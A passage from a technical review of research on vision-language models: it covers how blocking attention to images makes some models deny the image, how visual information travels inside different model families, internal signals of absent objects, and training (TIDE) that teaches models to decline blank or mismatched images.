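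The accuracy figures therefore describe replies in which one step lacked the image, and in some of them the model still had access to the image when it named the fruit. Accuracy would probably be lower if the model had no image information at any step.

### How one blocked step shapes the rest

The photograph also affected the denial rate, which for Qwen2.5-VL-7B was 61% for strawberries and 40% for the other fruits. The puzzles were paired with the photographs at random, so the rate should be about the same for every fruit if the model settled on a denial while it had no image information. A gap this large suggests that the model made part of the decision after the block ended.

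The token chosen at the blocked step stays in the model's input, so it still affects the reply once the image is back.

All the printed examples of denial and recovery begin with "not". Qwen2.5-VL probably writes "not" at the blocked step and regains access to the image at the next, where it has to continue "The fruit in the image is not". It may write "applicable", after which a reason such as a missing image fits well. Or it may take the fruit's name from the photograph, which gives "not oranges", and then have to repair a sentence that contradicts the picture. This would explain the strange grammar of the recoveries, and it would mean that the block itself produced only the word "not".

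Models depend heavily on their own earlier words to keep a sentence going. When Gupta and colleagues blocked attention to the text already written, replies from LLaVA-OneVision-7B fell into loops such as "the fruit in the fruit in the fruit", and only 26% contained an answer about the fruit, compared with 68% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. These results don't show that a false statement leads to more false statements.

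Text-only models provide better evidence for that. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) checked the factual claims in long answers and compared how often a claim was unsupported after an unsupported claim and after a supported one. The ratio of the first rate to the second rose from 1.08 in the smallest Qwen3 model tested to 1.71 in the 8B model. Hard topics alone could produce such a ratio, because every claim about an obscure person is more likely to be wrong. The ratio stayed above 1 when Chakrabarti used only answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, which reduces that problem but may not remove it.

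Chakrabarti also tested an intervention in which a stronger model scored each candidate word. Words became less likely to be chosen if the two models' disagreement about them was far from the average. Applying this only between an unsupported claim and the next claim prevented 21 to 60% of the second errors, so the words after a first error affect whether another follows.

*MM-Snowball* (2026) describes the same tendency in multimodal models over several turns of conversation, where a model treats its earlier answers as true and errors build up. A denial in the fruit experiment happens within one sentence, so neither work tests it directly.

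A simple test would be to leave the image unblocked and start the model's reply for it, up to and including "not". If Qwen2.5-VL-7B then continued with "applicable as there is no image", that opening would be enough to produce the denial. Running LLaVA-OneVision-7B with the same opening would show whether the families differ in the word they produce when the image is blocked, in how they continue after it, or in both.

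### What the judge counted

Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 44% denial rate includes replies that did not claim the image was missing. Gupta and colleagues told the judge to count a reply as a denial if it explicitly denied that a fruit was present or refused to answer. The judge counted "no image provided" under this rule, but also "not relevant to the math puzzle". The second reply is true, since the fruit has nothing to do with the puzzle, and it treats the image as present. Of the six denials printed in the paper, four mention a missing image and two say "not relevant". The researchers chose these examples, so the proportion in the full set could be quite different.

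It is also unclear how the scores treat recoveries. According to the paper's text, the judge accepts them as correct. But the judge's instructions list self-correction as a type of error, for use when the fruit is wrong, and give "I see no fruit... it is a cherry" as an example. The judge seems to have marked many recoveries as wrong. For the LLaVA-OneVision models, which don't recover, the share of correct fruits in the grids matches the accuracy table. For the Qwen2.5-VL models, the share is higher in the grids than in the table, at 55% against 37% for the 3B model and 38% against 28.5% for the 7B model.

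The gap would make sense if the grids record the fruit that a model finally named, while the accuracy table leaves out replies that began by denying it. In that case, about 18% of the 3B model's replies and 10% of the 7B model's were recoveries. This is an inference, because the grids have no separate column for recoveries. The gap could also arise if the grids and the table came from runs with different settings.

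The 25-token limit probably cuts off some replies before they recover. The opening words and the denial use up many of the tokens, and several printed replies break off mid-sentence. One from the 3B model ends just after suggesting that the fruit could be watermelons. A reply that said "not applicable" and was cut off a few words before naming the right fruit would count as a denial.

The basic contrast between the 7B models holds despite these problems. Even if only a quarter of the 410 denials mentioned a missing image, that would be about 100, compared with five denials of any kind from LLaVA-OneVision-7B. But the problems make the exact denial rate unreliable, and it remains unclear how many of the denials concern the image.

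### Whether Qwen2.5-VL learned to deny

Gupta and colleagues remark that Qwen2.5-VL-7B "may have been trained for this". They offer no evidence beyond the high rate of denial.

The developers' *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* partly supports the idea. The training data for finding objects included queries about kinds of object that don't exist, which could teach a model to report that something is absent. Half of the roughly two million examples used in supervised fine-tuning, a later stage in which a model learns from sample answers, were pure text, so the model had plenty of practice at answering without a picture. But the report's description of training doesn't mention examples in which a user refers to a missing image, and learning to recognise that an image is missing is different from learning that an object is absent from an image.

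Model size complicates the idea further. The report describes one training recipe for the whole family, but the 3B model denied seeing an image 14% of the time and the 7B model 44%. If training taught the behaviour, the larger model either learned it better or was less able to recover what the fruit was.

### The same models on a video task

The experiment used one task and one prompt, and the effect of blocking may depend on both. *From Vision to Language* (Testa, Wong and colleagues, 2026) applied attention blocking to the same two 7B models using short videos. Each prompt contained 16 frames and two Italian sentences, one true and one false. For example, a girl walks on a carpet in one sentence and on a path in the other. The researchers inserted each sentence as the model's reply and checked which one the model gave a higher probability.

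Blocking the reply's attention to the video in every layer changed accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points in either model. Blocking attention to the video from the question and the two options lowered accuracy by 5 to 16 points. For sentences about places and causes, this drop was more than 80% of the video's advantage over text alone. Both models had evidently extracted most of the relevant information from the video while processing the options, before the reply began.

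The fruit prompt offers no such options and doesn't mention a strawberry, so there is less reason for the model to prepare the name in advance, and the step at which it writes the name becomes critical. Testa and colleagues also placed the video before the text for both models, whereas Gupta and colleagues used a different order for each family. The study by Testa and colleagues can't show whether the difference in denial would carry over, because the models only scored ready-made sentences and couldn't deny anything.

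It is also unknown whether the contrast carries over to newer models. When Suhas and colleagues tested the successors of both families on OneScene-Bench, the models refused none of the questions, but that test removed the images instead of blocking attention to them.

### A second difference on spatial questions

The two families also differed when the researchers did not block attention. In the spatial task, where a photograph and its caption disagree, Qwen2.5-VL-7B reported both versions correctly in 50.7% of cases and LLaVA-OneVision-7B in 21.3%.

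The material comes from *Mixed Signals*, by Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka (2025). The researchers started with photographs that matched a statement about the position of two objects. They had GPT-4o mini expand the statement into a longer description, then replaced the spatial relation with its opposite.

LLaVA-OneVision-7B often repeated the caption's version as if it were in the photograph. When a photograph showed a horse behind a truck and the caption placed the horse in front, the model gave "in front of" for both. This resembles the leakage in the fruit experiment, but here the image was fully available. Gupta and colleagues found that the model's attention also favoured the caption, even at the words that described the photograph. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, attention to the image peaked at the photograph's relation, and attention to the caption peaked at the caption's.

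The increase in attention described earlier, which Gupta and colleagues call boosting, multiplies the weights on the right source by a factor β at the first word of each relation. Once the weights again add up to 1, a source with share α ends up with

$$\alpha' = \frac{\beta\alpha}{(1-\alpha) + \beta\alpha}$$

The researchers raised the share to 80% in LLaVA-OneVision-7B with α = 7.56% and β = 50, and to 94% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B with α = 7.18% and β = 200. These are drastic changes, although results for the LLaVA model varied by only about a point for β between 20 and 100.

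The boost brought LLaVA-OneVision-7B almost level with the unboosted Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gained 8.6 points and Qwen2.5-VL-7B only 2.7. The two 7B models started with nearly the same average share of attention on the image, so total attention can't explain the gap between them. Timing probably explains much of it, since LLaVA-OneVision-7B could identify the spatial relation in the photograph once it directed enough attention there at the right word.

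LLaVA-OneVision does not generally prefer text. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2025) paired pictures with false captions, such as a dog with "A photo of a cat", and asked models to report one or the other. LLaVA-OneVision lost far more accuracy when asked for the caption, because it tended to name what was in the picture. Qwen2.5-VL handled both requests about equally well on most sets of pictures. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which consist of very small images, it did poorly when asked about the picture and leaned towards the caption.

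The preference for the caption in the spatial task must therefore depend on something about that task, perhaps that relations are harder to read from a picture than objects. Naming a fruit is closer to what Hua and colleagues tested. In tasks of that kind, LLaVA-OneVision gives priority to the image when it is available, so a general preference for text is unlikely to explain why the model used words from the maths puzzle when attention was blocked.

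## How visual information travels inside different model families

The two families could also differ in how image information reaches the answer. On the direct route, the position where the answer forms attends to the image tokens. On the mediated route, the question's tokens attend to the image tokens, and the answer position then gets the image information from the question's tokens. The mediated route requires the question to come after the image.

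### Finding the route a model normally uses

Blocking can't show which route a model normally uses, so *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* also uses pairs of pictures that need different answers to the same question, such as a circle and a star. The researchers ran the model on both, copied the vectors of one group of tokens from the star run into the circle run, and measured

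$$R = \frac{P_{\text{copied}} - P_{\text{circle}}}{P_{\text{star}} - P_{\text{circle}}}$$

where each P is the probability of the answer "star" in that run. If it is 0.02 for the circle, 0.92 for the star and 0.47 after copying, R is 0.5, so the copied vectors carried half of the effect of changing the picture.

The main model, Qwen3-VL-4B, used different routes for different tasks. The researchers copied the question's vectors at every layer but left the original image tokens in place, so the two routes carried conflicting information. For questions about the relation between two objects, the answer followed the question's vectors in 98% of cases with simple shapes and 91% with natural images. For naming an object, the figures were 0% and 3%. For locating a single object, the model used the direct route from the image tokens with shapes (0%) and the route through the question's vectors with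 natural images (90%). The 8B and 32B versions behaved similarly.

The prompt also affects the route. Qwen3-VL-4B drew partly on the question's tokens to name an object when the prompt listed the permitted answers, but not when the question was reworded without a list. The fruit prompt has no such list, so naming the fruit most resembles the cases where this model used the direct route.

Qwen3-VL-4B's question tokens contain the object's identity, although its answers normally come from the image tokens. When the researchers replaced the picture with random noise and inserted the question tokens' vectors from a run with the real picture, the model still picked the right object from a fixed set of candidates for every shape and for 82% of the photographs.

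### The same blocks in three families

The researchers also blocked each route in Qwen3-VL-4B, InternVL3.5-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. Blocking the direct route at every layer changed scores little. The largest loss in any test was 9.6 percentage points for Qwen3-VL, 5.5 for LLaVA-1.5 and 2.9 for InternVL3.5, and some scores rose.

Blocking the question's tokens from attending to the image had much larger effects, which differed between model families. Each cell below gives the normal accuracy, the accuracy with this attention blocked, and, in brackets, the accuracy with a black image.

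| Task | Qwen3-VL-4B | InternVL3.5-4B | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a shape | 100 → 100 (25) | 100 → 100 (27) | 100 → 25 (25) |
| Locate a shape | 100 → 100 (24) | 100 → 100 (23) | 76 → 26 (28) |
| Relate two shapes | 100 → 90 (25) | 100 → 63 (28) | 29 → 25 (25) |
| Relate two objects, computer-generated scenes | 95 → 53 (25) | 82 → 63 (25) | 67 → 25 (25) |
| Relate two objects, photographs | 77 → 49 (37) | 74 → 51 (36) | 55 → 29 (31) |
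| Locate an object, photographs | 56 → 39 (25) | 52 → 37 (26) | 46 → 25 (26) |

Qwen3-VL lost about 40 points on two sets of questions about relations but none when naming or locating a single shape. LLaVA-1.5 fell to within about four points of its score with a black picture on all ten tests, even though the answer position could still attend directly to the image.

That is odd, because the copying test gave the opposite result for naming. LLaVA-1.5, like the other two models, took the shape's name from the image tokens. Perhaps the model needs some image information in the question tokens before it can look up the name, or the block damages those tokens so badly that the answer position no longer has a usable question. The scoring can't separate these explanations, because it picks the most probable permitted answer even if the model would have written nonsense.

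Some of the difference may also come from special tokens, which the researchers did not block. Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 have a marker after the image that could pass information on to the question, while LLaVA-1.5 has no such marker. LLaVA-1.5 also has an older language model than LLaVA-OneVision, the model that guessed "banana", so its collapse is weak evidence about LLaVA-OneVision.

### The two families from the fruit experiment

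In the video task, where both 7B models relied mainly on the mediated route, Testa and colleagues also blocked only certain words in the true and false sentences from attending to the video. Blocking nouns affected both models. Overall, the probability of the sentences fell less in LLaVA-OneVision than in Qwen2.5-VL, and LLaVA-OneVision's largest drops were often at the words that distinguished the true sentence from the false one.

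The difference is real but modest. In Qwen2.5-VL, the probabilities of the true and the false sentence both fell, which doesn't necessarily change the model's choice between them. A smaller check on English translations gave broadly similar results.

Attention patterns are also similar across families. *Tinted Frames* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B attends more to the relevant region for open questions than for multiple-choice or yes/no questions. Qwen3-VL, GLM-4.1V and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 behaved similarly. Gemma 3 partly differed, since it could attend more to the image as a whole for yes/no questions than for open ones.

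A single model's dependence on the image can also change with the text it is given. Osaka and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-32B a text that listed the colour of every object it had to count. Blocking the answer's attention to the image then did not reduce accuracy. When the text listed the same objects without their colours, blocking still reduced accuracy. The result was the same for InternVL3-14B on single questions, but less clear on follow-up questions.

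Models in one series can differ as much as models from different developers. In *What do vision-language models see in the context?*, dos Santos, Colombini and Avila (2025) put example images with captions in the prompt before asking for a new caption. With eight or more examples, LLaVA-1.5's score dropped to zero, while LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave's stayed stable. This may be because LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave was trained on documents that mix several images and texts, and LLaVA-1.5 on single image-text pairs, though the two also have different language models. Blacking out the example images made little difference to most of the models tested, so some models with each kind of training relied mainly on the captions.

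### Heads that favour the picture or the caption

In the false-caption experiments by Hua and colleagues, InstructBLIP tended to favour the picture over the caption, as LLaVA-OneVision did. LLaVA-1.5 often followed the caption on two of the five sets of pictures, as Qwen2.5-VL did on the very small images. Whether a model favours the picture or the caption therefore depends on the pictures as well as the model family.

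The models failed even though they retained information from both the picture and the caption. On one set of photographs, simple classifiers could recover both the picture's label and the caption's label from the internal vectors of all four models. Another classifier could tell almost perfectly whether the picture and caption agreed.

Hua and colleagues then sorted the vectors into groups by similarity and checked which labels the groups matched. For the small images, Qwen2.5-VL's vectors grouped by caption even when the question was about the picture. For ordinary photographs, the grouping changed with the question. Across models and tasks, accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with how much better the groups matched the requested input than the other one. This high correlation is not very surprising, because the vectors came from the last layer, just before the output, where one would expect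 them to resemble the answer.

Changing individual attention heads is a better test of cause. In Qwen2.5-VL, Hua and colleagues found "router heads", which favour whichever input the question is about, and "promotion heads", which favour either the picture or the caption regardless of the question. The table gives accuracy after the researchers multiplied one head's output by ten.

| Head multiplied by ten | Photographs, asked about picture | Photographs, asked about caption | Small images, asked about picture |
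|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 86.0% | 34.5% |
| Router head | 95.2% | 92.3% | 44.5% |
| Picture-promoting head | 96.3% | 55.0% | 47.5% |
| Caption-promoting head | 73.5% | 96.3% | 24.8% |

A single head can shift the balance considerably, although even the best result for the small images was below 50%. The researchers looked for these heads only in Qwen2.5-VL, so it is unknown whether LLaVA-OneVision lacks router heads or has them but with less influence. The experiment also gave the model two usable answers to choose between, whereas the blocked fruit prompt has none.

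### Signs that an answer is correct

In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) looked for internal signs that an answer was right in LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. How sharply a model focused its attention on one part of the image was almost uncorrelated with whether its answer was correct (a correlation of 0.001 over 3,090 examples). Attention still mattered, since hiding the 30% of image patches that received the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 points in LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 in PaliGemma.

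The internal vectors were much more informative. The researchers used them to train a classifier to pick out correct answers to yes/no questions about objects. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, the classifier would rank the correct one higher 96% of the time in LLaVA-1.5 and 97% in Qwen2-VL, but only 74% in PaliGemma.

Mann and colleagues also claim a sharp split between the families. They report that LLaVA-1.5 keeps this information in a few fragile neurons near the end, while the other two models spread it widely. The evidence for the split is thin. Disabling the five most important neurons in LLaVA-1.5 lowered accuracy from 54.5% to 52.5% on 200 questions, a net loss of four answers. Disabling 2,000 random neurons in one layer of Qwen2-VL raised its accuracy from 55% to 57% on 100 questions. Qwen2-VL started so low that further damage may have had little left to destroy, and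 random neurons are a gentler test than selected ones. (Disabling ten selected neurons had no effect on Qwen2-VL either, according to the text.)

The architectural explanation is also doubtful. Mann and colleagues describe LLaVA-1.5 as "late fusion" and Qwen2-VL as "early fusion", but both models place image tokens in the decoder's sequence.

### Neurons that respond to absent things

A signal that something is missing would be more relevant to denial. In *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens*, Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2025) found neurons that respond when a word in the question refers to something absent from the picture. The researchers used pairs of pictures differing in one respect, such as a dog lying in a meadow and a dog lying on a bed. A model asked about the bed should say no to the first picture and yes to the second.

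LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 95.2% of yes-or-no questions correctly when the right answwas yes, but only 48.0% when it was no. It answered 88.6% correctly when the questions were open, such as "What is the dog lying on?" So it could often answer correctly that a dog was lying in a meadow, but still answer yes when asked whether the dog was lying on a bed.

To find the neurons, Kim and colleagues recorded each neuron's activity at words for things in the picture and at words for things that weren't. They divided the range of activity into bins and scored each neuron by

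$$S = 1 - \sum_k \sqrt{p_k\,q_k}$$

where p_k and q_k are the shares of present and absent words in bin k. A neuron that behaves the same for both gets zero. With two bins, a neuron that is quiet for 90% of present words and active for 90% of absent ones gets 1 − (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.4. High-scoring neurons were most common in the middle layers of all the models examined.

The researchers trained a small detector on these neurons for each model and let its verdict replace the model's answer.

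| Correct "no" answers | Model's own answer | Detector's answer |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 48.0% | 77.5% |
| mPLUG-Owl2-7B | 57.3% | 83.0% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 71.2% | 85.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 72.7% | 86.7% |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 75.0% | 80.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 86.7% | 86.7% |

The models' own answers vary far more than the detectors'. Much of the variation between families therefore seems to come from how strongly the signal affects each model's answer. Kim and colleagues also found that the neurons were highly active even when the model gave "no" a low probability.

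The detector is an imperfect measure of what a model has registered, though. The researchers trained it only on questions that the model had answered correctly. On all three versions of the POPE test, which asks about objects, it reduced Qwen2-VL's overall accuracy because it rejected too many objects that were present.

Kim and colleagues tested whether the neurons affect answers by switching off 900 of them, about 0.25% of the total, in LLaVA-1.5. Correct "no" answers fell from 48.0% to 41.5%. Doubling the neurons' activity raised the figure to 50.5%, while changing random neurons moved it by at most half a percentage point. The neurons therefore influence answers somewhat, but boosting them fixed only a small part of the problem. Every question came with an intact image, so it is unknown whether the same neurons respond when the image is missing or blocked.

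### Probing for mirages

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for a sign that a model is answering as it would without the image. They asked each question with and without its image. They labelled the reply given with the image "mirage-like" if the reply without it gave the same answer in similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if the reply without it admitted that something was missing.

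Because the wording of a question could reveal the label, GPT-4o mini rephrased each question four times, and the test used only pairs in which one version led to a mirage and another didn't. On questions about medical scans, a simple classifier trained on these pairs identified the label from the internal vectors 75% of the time in Ovis2.5-2B and 72% in Qwen3-VL-32B. A classifier given only the words of the replies was right 62% and 59% of the time, respectively. The vectors therefore contain information beyond the wording, but the advantage is moderate.

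Another classifier, which used the difference between the vectors with and without the image, reached 97% and 96%. These scores are less informative than they appear because the researchers fed each conversation back into the model together with its reply, so the run without the image probably included the admission that had determined the label.

Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of mirage. The model either answers from the text alone or builds up a false picture internally and answers from that. Their main evidence is that mirages were easier to detect for the medical scans, where the question's text gave little help with the answer. They present the distinction as a hypothesis, and other differences between the benchmarks could also explain the detection result. They dropped a third model, GLM-4.6-flash, from the main results because it so rarely reported a missing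 image on three of the four benchmarks.

### Why a readable signal may have no effect

A classifier can find information that the model never uses. Suppose a vector has two numbers, a and b, where b records whether the image is missing, and the later layers compute the score for a denial as 2a. A classifier could read b perfectly, but changing b would not change the reply. This may be what happened when classifiers detected black pictures almost perfectly in models that made up answers about them, and when a classifier could tell that a picture and its caption disagreed.

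To test whether the signal causes denial, researchers could remove the direction that a classifier found, strengthen it, or copy it from a run in which the model said the image was missing, and then check how the reply changes. If the signal causes denial, strengthening it should turn guesses into denials, and removing it should do the reverse. Random changes of the same size should have neither effect, and answers to ordinary questions should stay the same. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not run such tests and that their result is a correlation.

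### Do internal differences predict denial?

None of the internal differences found so far predicts which family will deny an image. The most thoroughly studied difference is the route that image information takes through the model. But this can't by itself explain why the two 7B models replied very differently under total blocking, which closes both routes so that no image information arrives.

Routes could matter more under lazy blocking, which leaves the mediated route open. Because of the order of the prompts, LLaVA-OneVision-7B had far more tokens that could hold the fruit's name than Qwen2.5-VL-7B did, so it should have lost fewer points. Instead, it lost 31.5 points, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost only 18.6.

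Signals of absence don't distinguish the families either. Kim and colleagues could read them in every family they tested, including LLaVA and Qwen, and a model's tendency to say "no" did not follow from how readable they were. The families might differ in how such a signal is linked to the first word of the reply, but nobody has measured that link in both models.

Researchers could do this with the fruit prompts. At the blocked step, they could compare the probability of "not" with that of a fruit's name in each model, then strengthen or remove that model's own absence signal. If the signal were equally readable in both models but raised the probability of "not" only in Qwen2.5-VL, that would be the first internal difference tied to denial. It would not show whether the architecture or the training had created the link.

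## Training experiments that change whether a model declines

Retraining a model can show which examples make it decline, while comparing finished models can't show why one denies the image and another guesses. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* reports retraining experiments on ten models, using a method called TIDE (Training with Informative-Divergence Evidence).

### Why ordinary training leaves the reply open

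The paper's theory starts from the earlier point that a model loses little by ignoring the image if the question nearly determines the answer. It measures how far a model's answers depend on the image by

$$G = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid Q,V)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid Q,V')\big)\right]$$

where V′ is another image that could accompany the same question, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. G is zero only if the answer probabilities never change with the image. The best model with G = 0 misses the minimum loss by exactly I(A;V|Q), the information that the image adds.

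That quantity is an average over all the training questions, so it can easily hide a serious fault. Suppose the text determines the answer to 90% of the questions, and the other 10% are yes/no questions on which it gives no hint. A model that never uses the image then has an average loss of 0.1 × 0.69 = 0.07 nats and is right 95% of the time, although it is guessing whenever the picture matters. The proof shows that this model's loss is close to that of one that uses the image, but not that training will produce a model that ignores the image.

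Real questions vary in how much they need the picture. The researchers tested five models on 4,751 questions from ten benchmarks, with and without the images. The picture raised accuracy by 77 percentage points on scanned documents but by only one point on a set of difficult medical exam questions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate was 19% on the document questions and 61% on the exam questions, which looks consistent with the theory. But of these two sets, only the exam questions were multiple-choice. Across the five models, those that gained less from the picture on a benchmark tended to answer more often without it, but this relationship nearly disappeared within the multiple-choice questions and within the open-ended ones. The question format may therefore matter more than how predictable the answers are.

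The second part of the theory is about blank and mismatched pictures, which ordinary training omits. Two models that give the same outputs on every training example have the same loss, even if one declines when the picture is blank and the other invents an answer.

The researchers suppose that a model fills this gap by averaging over the images it would expect for the question:

$$p(a \mid q, \varnothing) = \int p(a \mid q, v)\,\hat{p}(v \mid q)\,dv$$

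Here ∅ is the blank and p̂(v|q) is the model's expectation of the image. If questions about fractures usually come with X-rays that show one, the model will answer as if it saw a fracture. This would explain why the invented diagnoses in Asadi and colleagues' study leaned towards disease, but nobody has directly tested the averaging assumption.

### The two training stages

TIDE's first stage is meant to make ignoring the image costly. For each question q with answer a, the researchers compare the correct image v₀ with K − 1 incorrect ones. The loss in their proof is

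$$L = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(a \mid q, v_0)}{\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} p(a \mid q, v_k)}\right]$$

The paper divides each term by the answer's probability with a blank image, but this factor cancels. With five candidate images, a model that ignores the image gives them all the same score, so the fraction is 1/5 and the loss is 1.61. If the answer has a probability of 0.8 with the correct image and 0.2 with each of the others, the fraction is 0.8/1.6 and the loss falls to 0.69. The paper proves that when this loss is added to the ordinary one, no model that ignores the image can be optimal, provided the image carries any information about the answer.

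However, the first stage as run uses a different loss, which the proof doesn't cover. This loss rewards similarity between the vectors for a question and those for its correct image. It doesn't use the answer, and training updates only the projector. In a preliminary study, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the proved loss, and the model learned to rank the correct image first 94% of the time, up from 75%. Its mirage rate, according to a judge that read only the replies, fell only from 75.9% to 71.8%. Because the blank term cancels, the proved loss contains nothing about what to say when the picture is blank.

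The second stage supplies that missing lesson. Each of 3,000 training questions appears four times:

- with its valid image, where the target is the correct answer;
- with a black image, where the target is a sentence saying that the image is blank;
- with a wrong image of the same kind, such as another chest X-ray;
- with an unrelated image, such as a whiteboard for a question about a scan.

For both wrong images, the target response is that the image doesn't show what the question asks about. The researchers train low-rank adapters, which are small additions to the decoder's attention layers, and keep the original weights unchanged.

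Nearly all of the benefit comes from this second stage. In one run on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it reduced the mirage rate to 6.1% by itself and to 6.0% after the first stage. In another run, the first stage alone raised the rate from 45.0% to 72.6%. Reversing the order left the rate at 55.0% on average, because changing the projector altered the vectors that the adapters had learned to work with. The model still declined black images but again answered questions about wrong ones. This evidence therefore supports the claim about missing training examples much better than it supports the claim about the loss.

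### Results on ten models

The test has 1,000 new questions from the same ten benchmarks, each with the same four kinds of image. GPT-5.5 judges every reply using a caption of the image the model received. It counts a reply to an invalid image as a mirage unless the reply acknowledges the problem or describes what a wrong image shows. The mirage rate is the share of the 3,000 invalid inputs that lead to a mirage. False abstention is the share of the 1,000 valid images for which the model fails to answer.

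The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B four times with different random seeds, two other models twice each, and the remaining seven once each. The mirage rate fell in all 15 runs, from 45.0–88.2% before training to 2.9–18.1% after.

| Model | Mirage rate, before → after | False abstention after | Accuracy on valid images, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (mean of four runs) | 45.0% → 9.4% | 14.8% | 47.0% → 49.1% |
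| Qwen2-VL-7B | 69.9% → 11.8% | 5.8% | 49.5% → 49.9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B | 49.4% → 15.3% | 9.5% | 28.0% → 34.5% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 70.6% → 12.2% | 3.9% | 48.7% → 52.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 76.0% → 16.5% | 2.6% | 55.8% → 54.6% |
| InternVL3-8B, first run | 70.7% → 13.5% | 6.2% | 52.9% → 49.6% |
| InternVL3-8B, second run | 70.7% → 2.9% | 44.3% | 52.9% → 35.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B, first run | 60.3% → 13.4% | 5.2% | 49.8% → 52.0% |
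| Gemma-3-12B, second run | 60.3% → 5.4% | 22.3% | 49.8% → 45.3% |
| Pixtral-12B | 70.4% → 16.9% | 6.1% | 46.0% → 46.9% |
| Idefics3-8B | 88.2% → 16.0% | 6.9% | 45.4% → 41.0% |
| Aya-Vision-8B | 68.1% → 18.1% | 3.9% | 42.7% → 38.9% |

Llama 3.2 Vision improved about as much as the others, although its cross-attention design keeps the image outside the text sequence. Models of either design can evidently learn to decline.

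Most of the remaining mirages occur with wrong images of the same kind as the right one. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the mirage rate fell from 73.9% to 0.4% for black images and from 23.7% to 3.5% for unrelated ones, but only from 37.5% to 24.4% for images of the same kind. These are the hardest because the model has to notice, for example, that a valid chest X-ray doesn't show what the question asks about.

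Before training, LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B had the table's lowest mirage rate for black images, 47.6%. As in the earlier black-image study, a LLaVA model made up fewer answers than Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

### How far to trust the rates

The judge flags too many replies as mirages. Two people labelled 420 replies without knowing its verdicts, and a third settled their disagreements. Based on these labels, weighted to represent the full set, the judge caught 96% of the mirages, but only 60% of the replies it flagged were mirages. The two labellers disagreed on 46 of 140 replies to wrong images of the same kind and 13 of 140 replies to black images.

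This error hardly affects the size of the improvement. In one run on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the rate fell by about 70% according to both the judge (from 44.8% to 13.9%) and the human labels (from 39.4% to 11.8%). Giving the judge captions instead of images also makes little difference, since its verdicts were the same 97.9% of the time.

During earlier development, the researchers had inspected many of the test questions, or other questions that used the same images. On the 288 test questions without this overlap, TIDE still reduced the mirage rate in all 15 runs, to between 2.0% and 12.0%.

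A bigger concern is that the invalid test images were made the same way as the training ones. When the researchers removed one of the ten benchmarks from training and tested on it, the average mirage rate was 9.0%, almost the same as with all ten included. They also tested one trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MMStar, a separate benchmark, with wrong images they chose by different rules. The mirage rate on MMStar fell from 38.0% to 5.2%, and accuracy on valid images stayed at about 56%.

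None of these tests removes the image completely, and some models treat missing and black images very differently. The best evidence on missing images comes from HallusionBench, a benchmark in which 178 questions have no picture. The original Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined none of them, and the trained model declined 80. The effect of training on black images therefore partly carried over to missing ones.

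### Which examples teach a model to decline

To find out which data matter, the researchers retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B's adapters on different sets of examples, skipping the first stage. They kept the number of training steps the same and tested on a separate set of 500 questions.

| Training examples | Mirage rate, all invalid images | Black | Wrong, same kind | Unrelated | False abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
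| None (original model) | 44.7% | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Valid images only | 96.4% | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Valid and black | 61.1% | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| Valid and wrong, same kind | 30.9% | 62.4% | 25.4% | 5.0% | 10.8% |
| Valid and unrelated | 41.1% | 67.8% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 2.8% |
| Valid and both wrong kinds | 12.8% | 21.8% | 15.0% | 1.6% | 26.4% |
| All four kinds | 6.1% | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |
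| Valid images, with generic refusals | 77.3% | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |
| LRV-Instruction | 73.9% | 82.2% | 73.2% | 66.4% | 1.4% |

Training on valid images alone more than doubled the mirage rate. The original model already detected many invalid images, but brief training on ordinary question answering almost completely removed that ability. One likely reason is that most target answers were a few tokens long, so the model learned to give a brief answer and stop. A developer could therefore accidentally make a model less likely to decline.

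After training on black images, the model learned to decline black images and almost nothing else. Training on wrong images of the same kind was more useful because the model also learned to decline unrelated images.

The experiment with generic refusals tested whether a model only needs practice at declining. The researchers kept the valid images but asked questions that no picture can answer, such as where someone took the photograph or what happened later. They used the same refusal sentence as before and three refusals for every ordinary answer, yet the mirage rate was still 77.3%. The model had learned to react to the question. It declined about 60% of invalid images on the three benchmarks of documents and scene text, whose questions resembled the unanswerable ones, but at most 5% on the other seven.

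LRV-Instruction, an existing training set, teaches models to reject false claims about a valid picture, such as a mention of an object that isn't there. It did no better at teaching the model to respond to an invalid picture. Qwen2.5-VL's developers also included queries about nonexistent objects in its training, but these may not have been enough to teach it to report a missing image. However, data added to a finished model could have a different effect from data in the original training.

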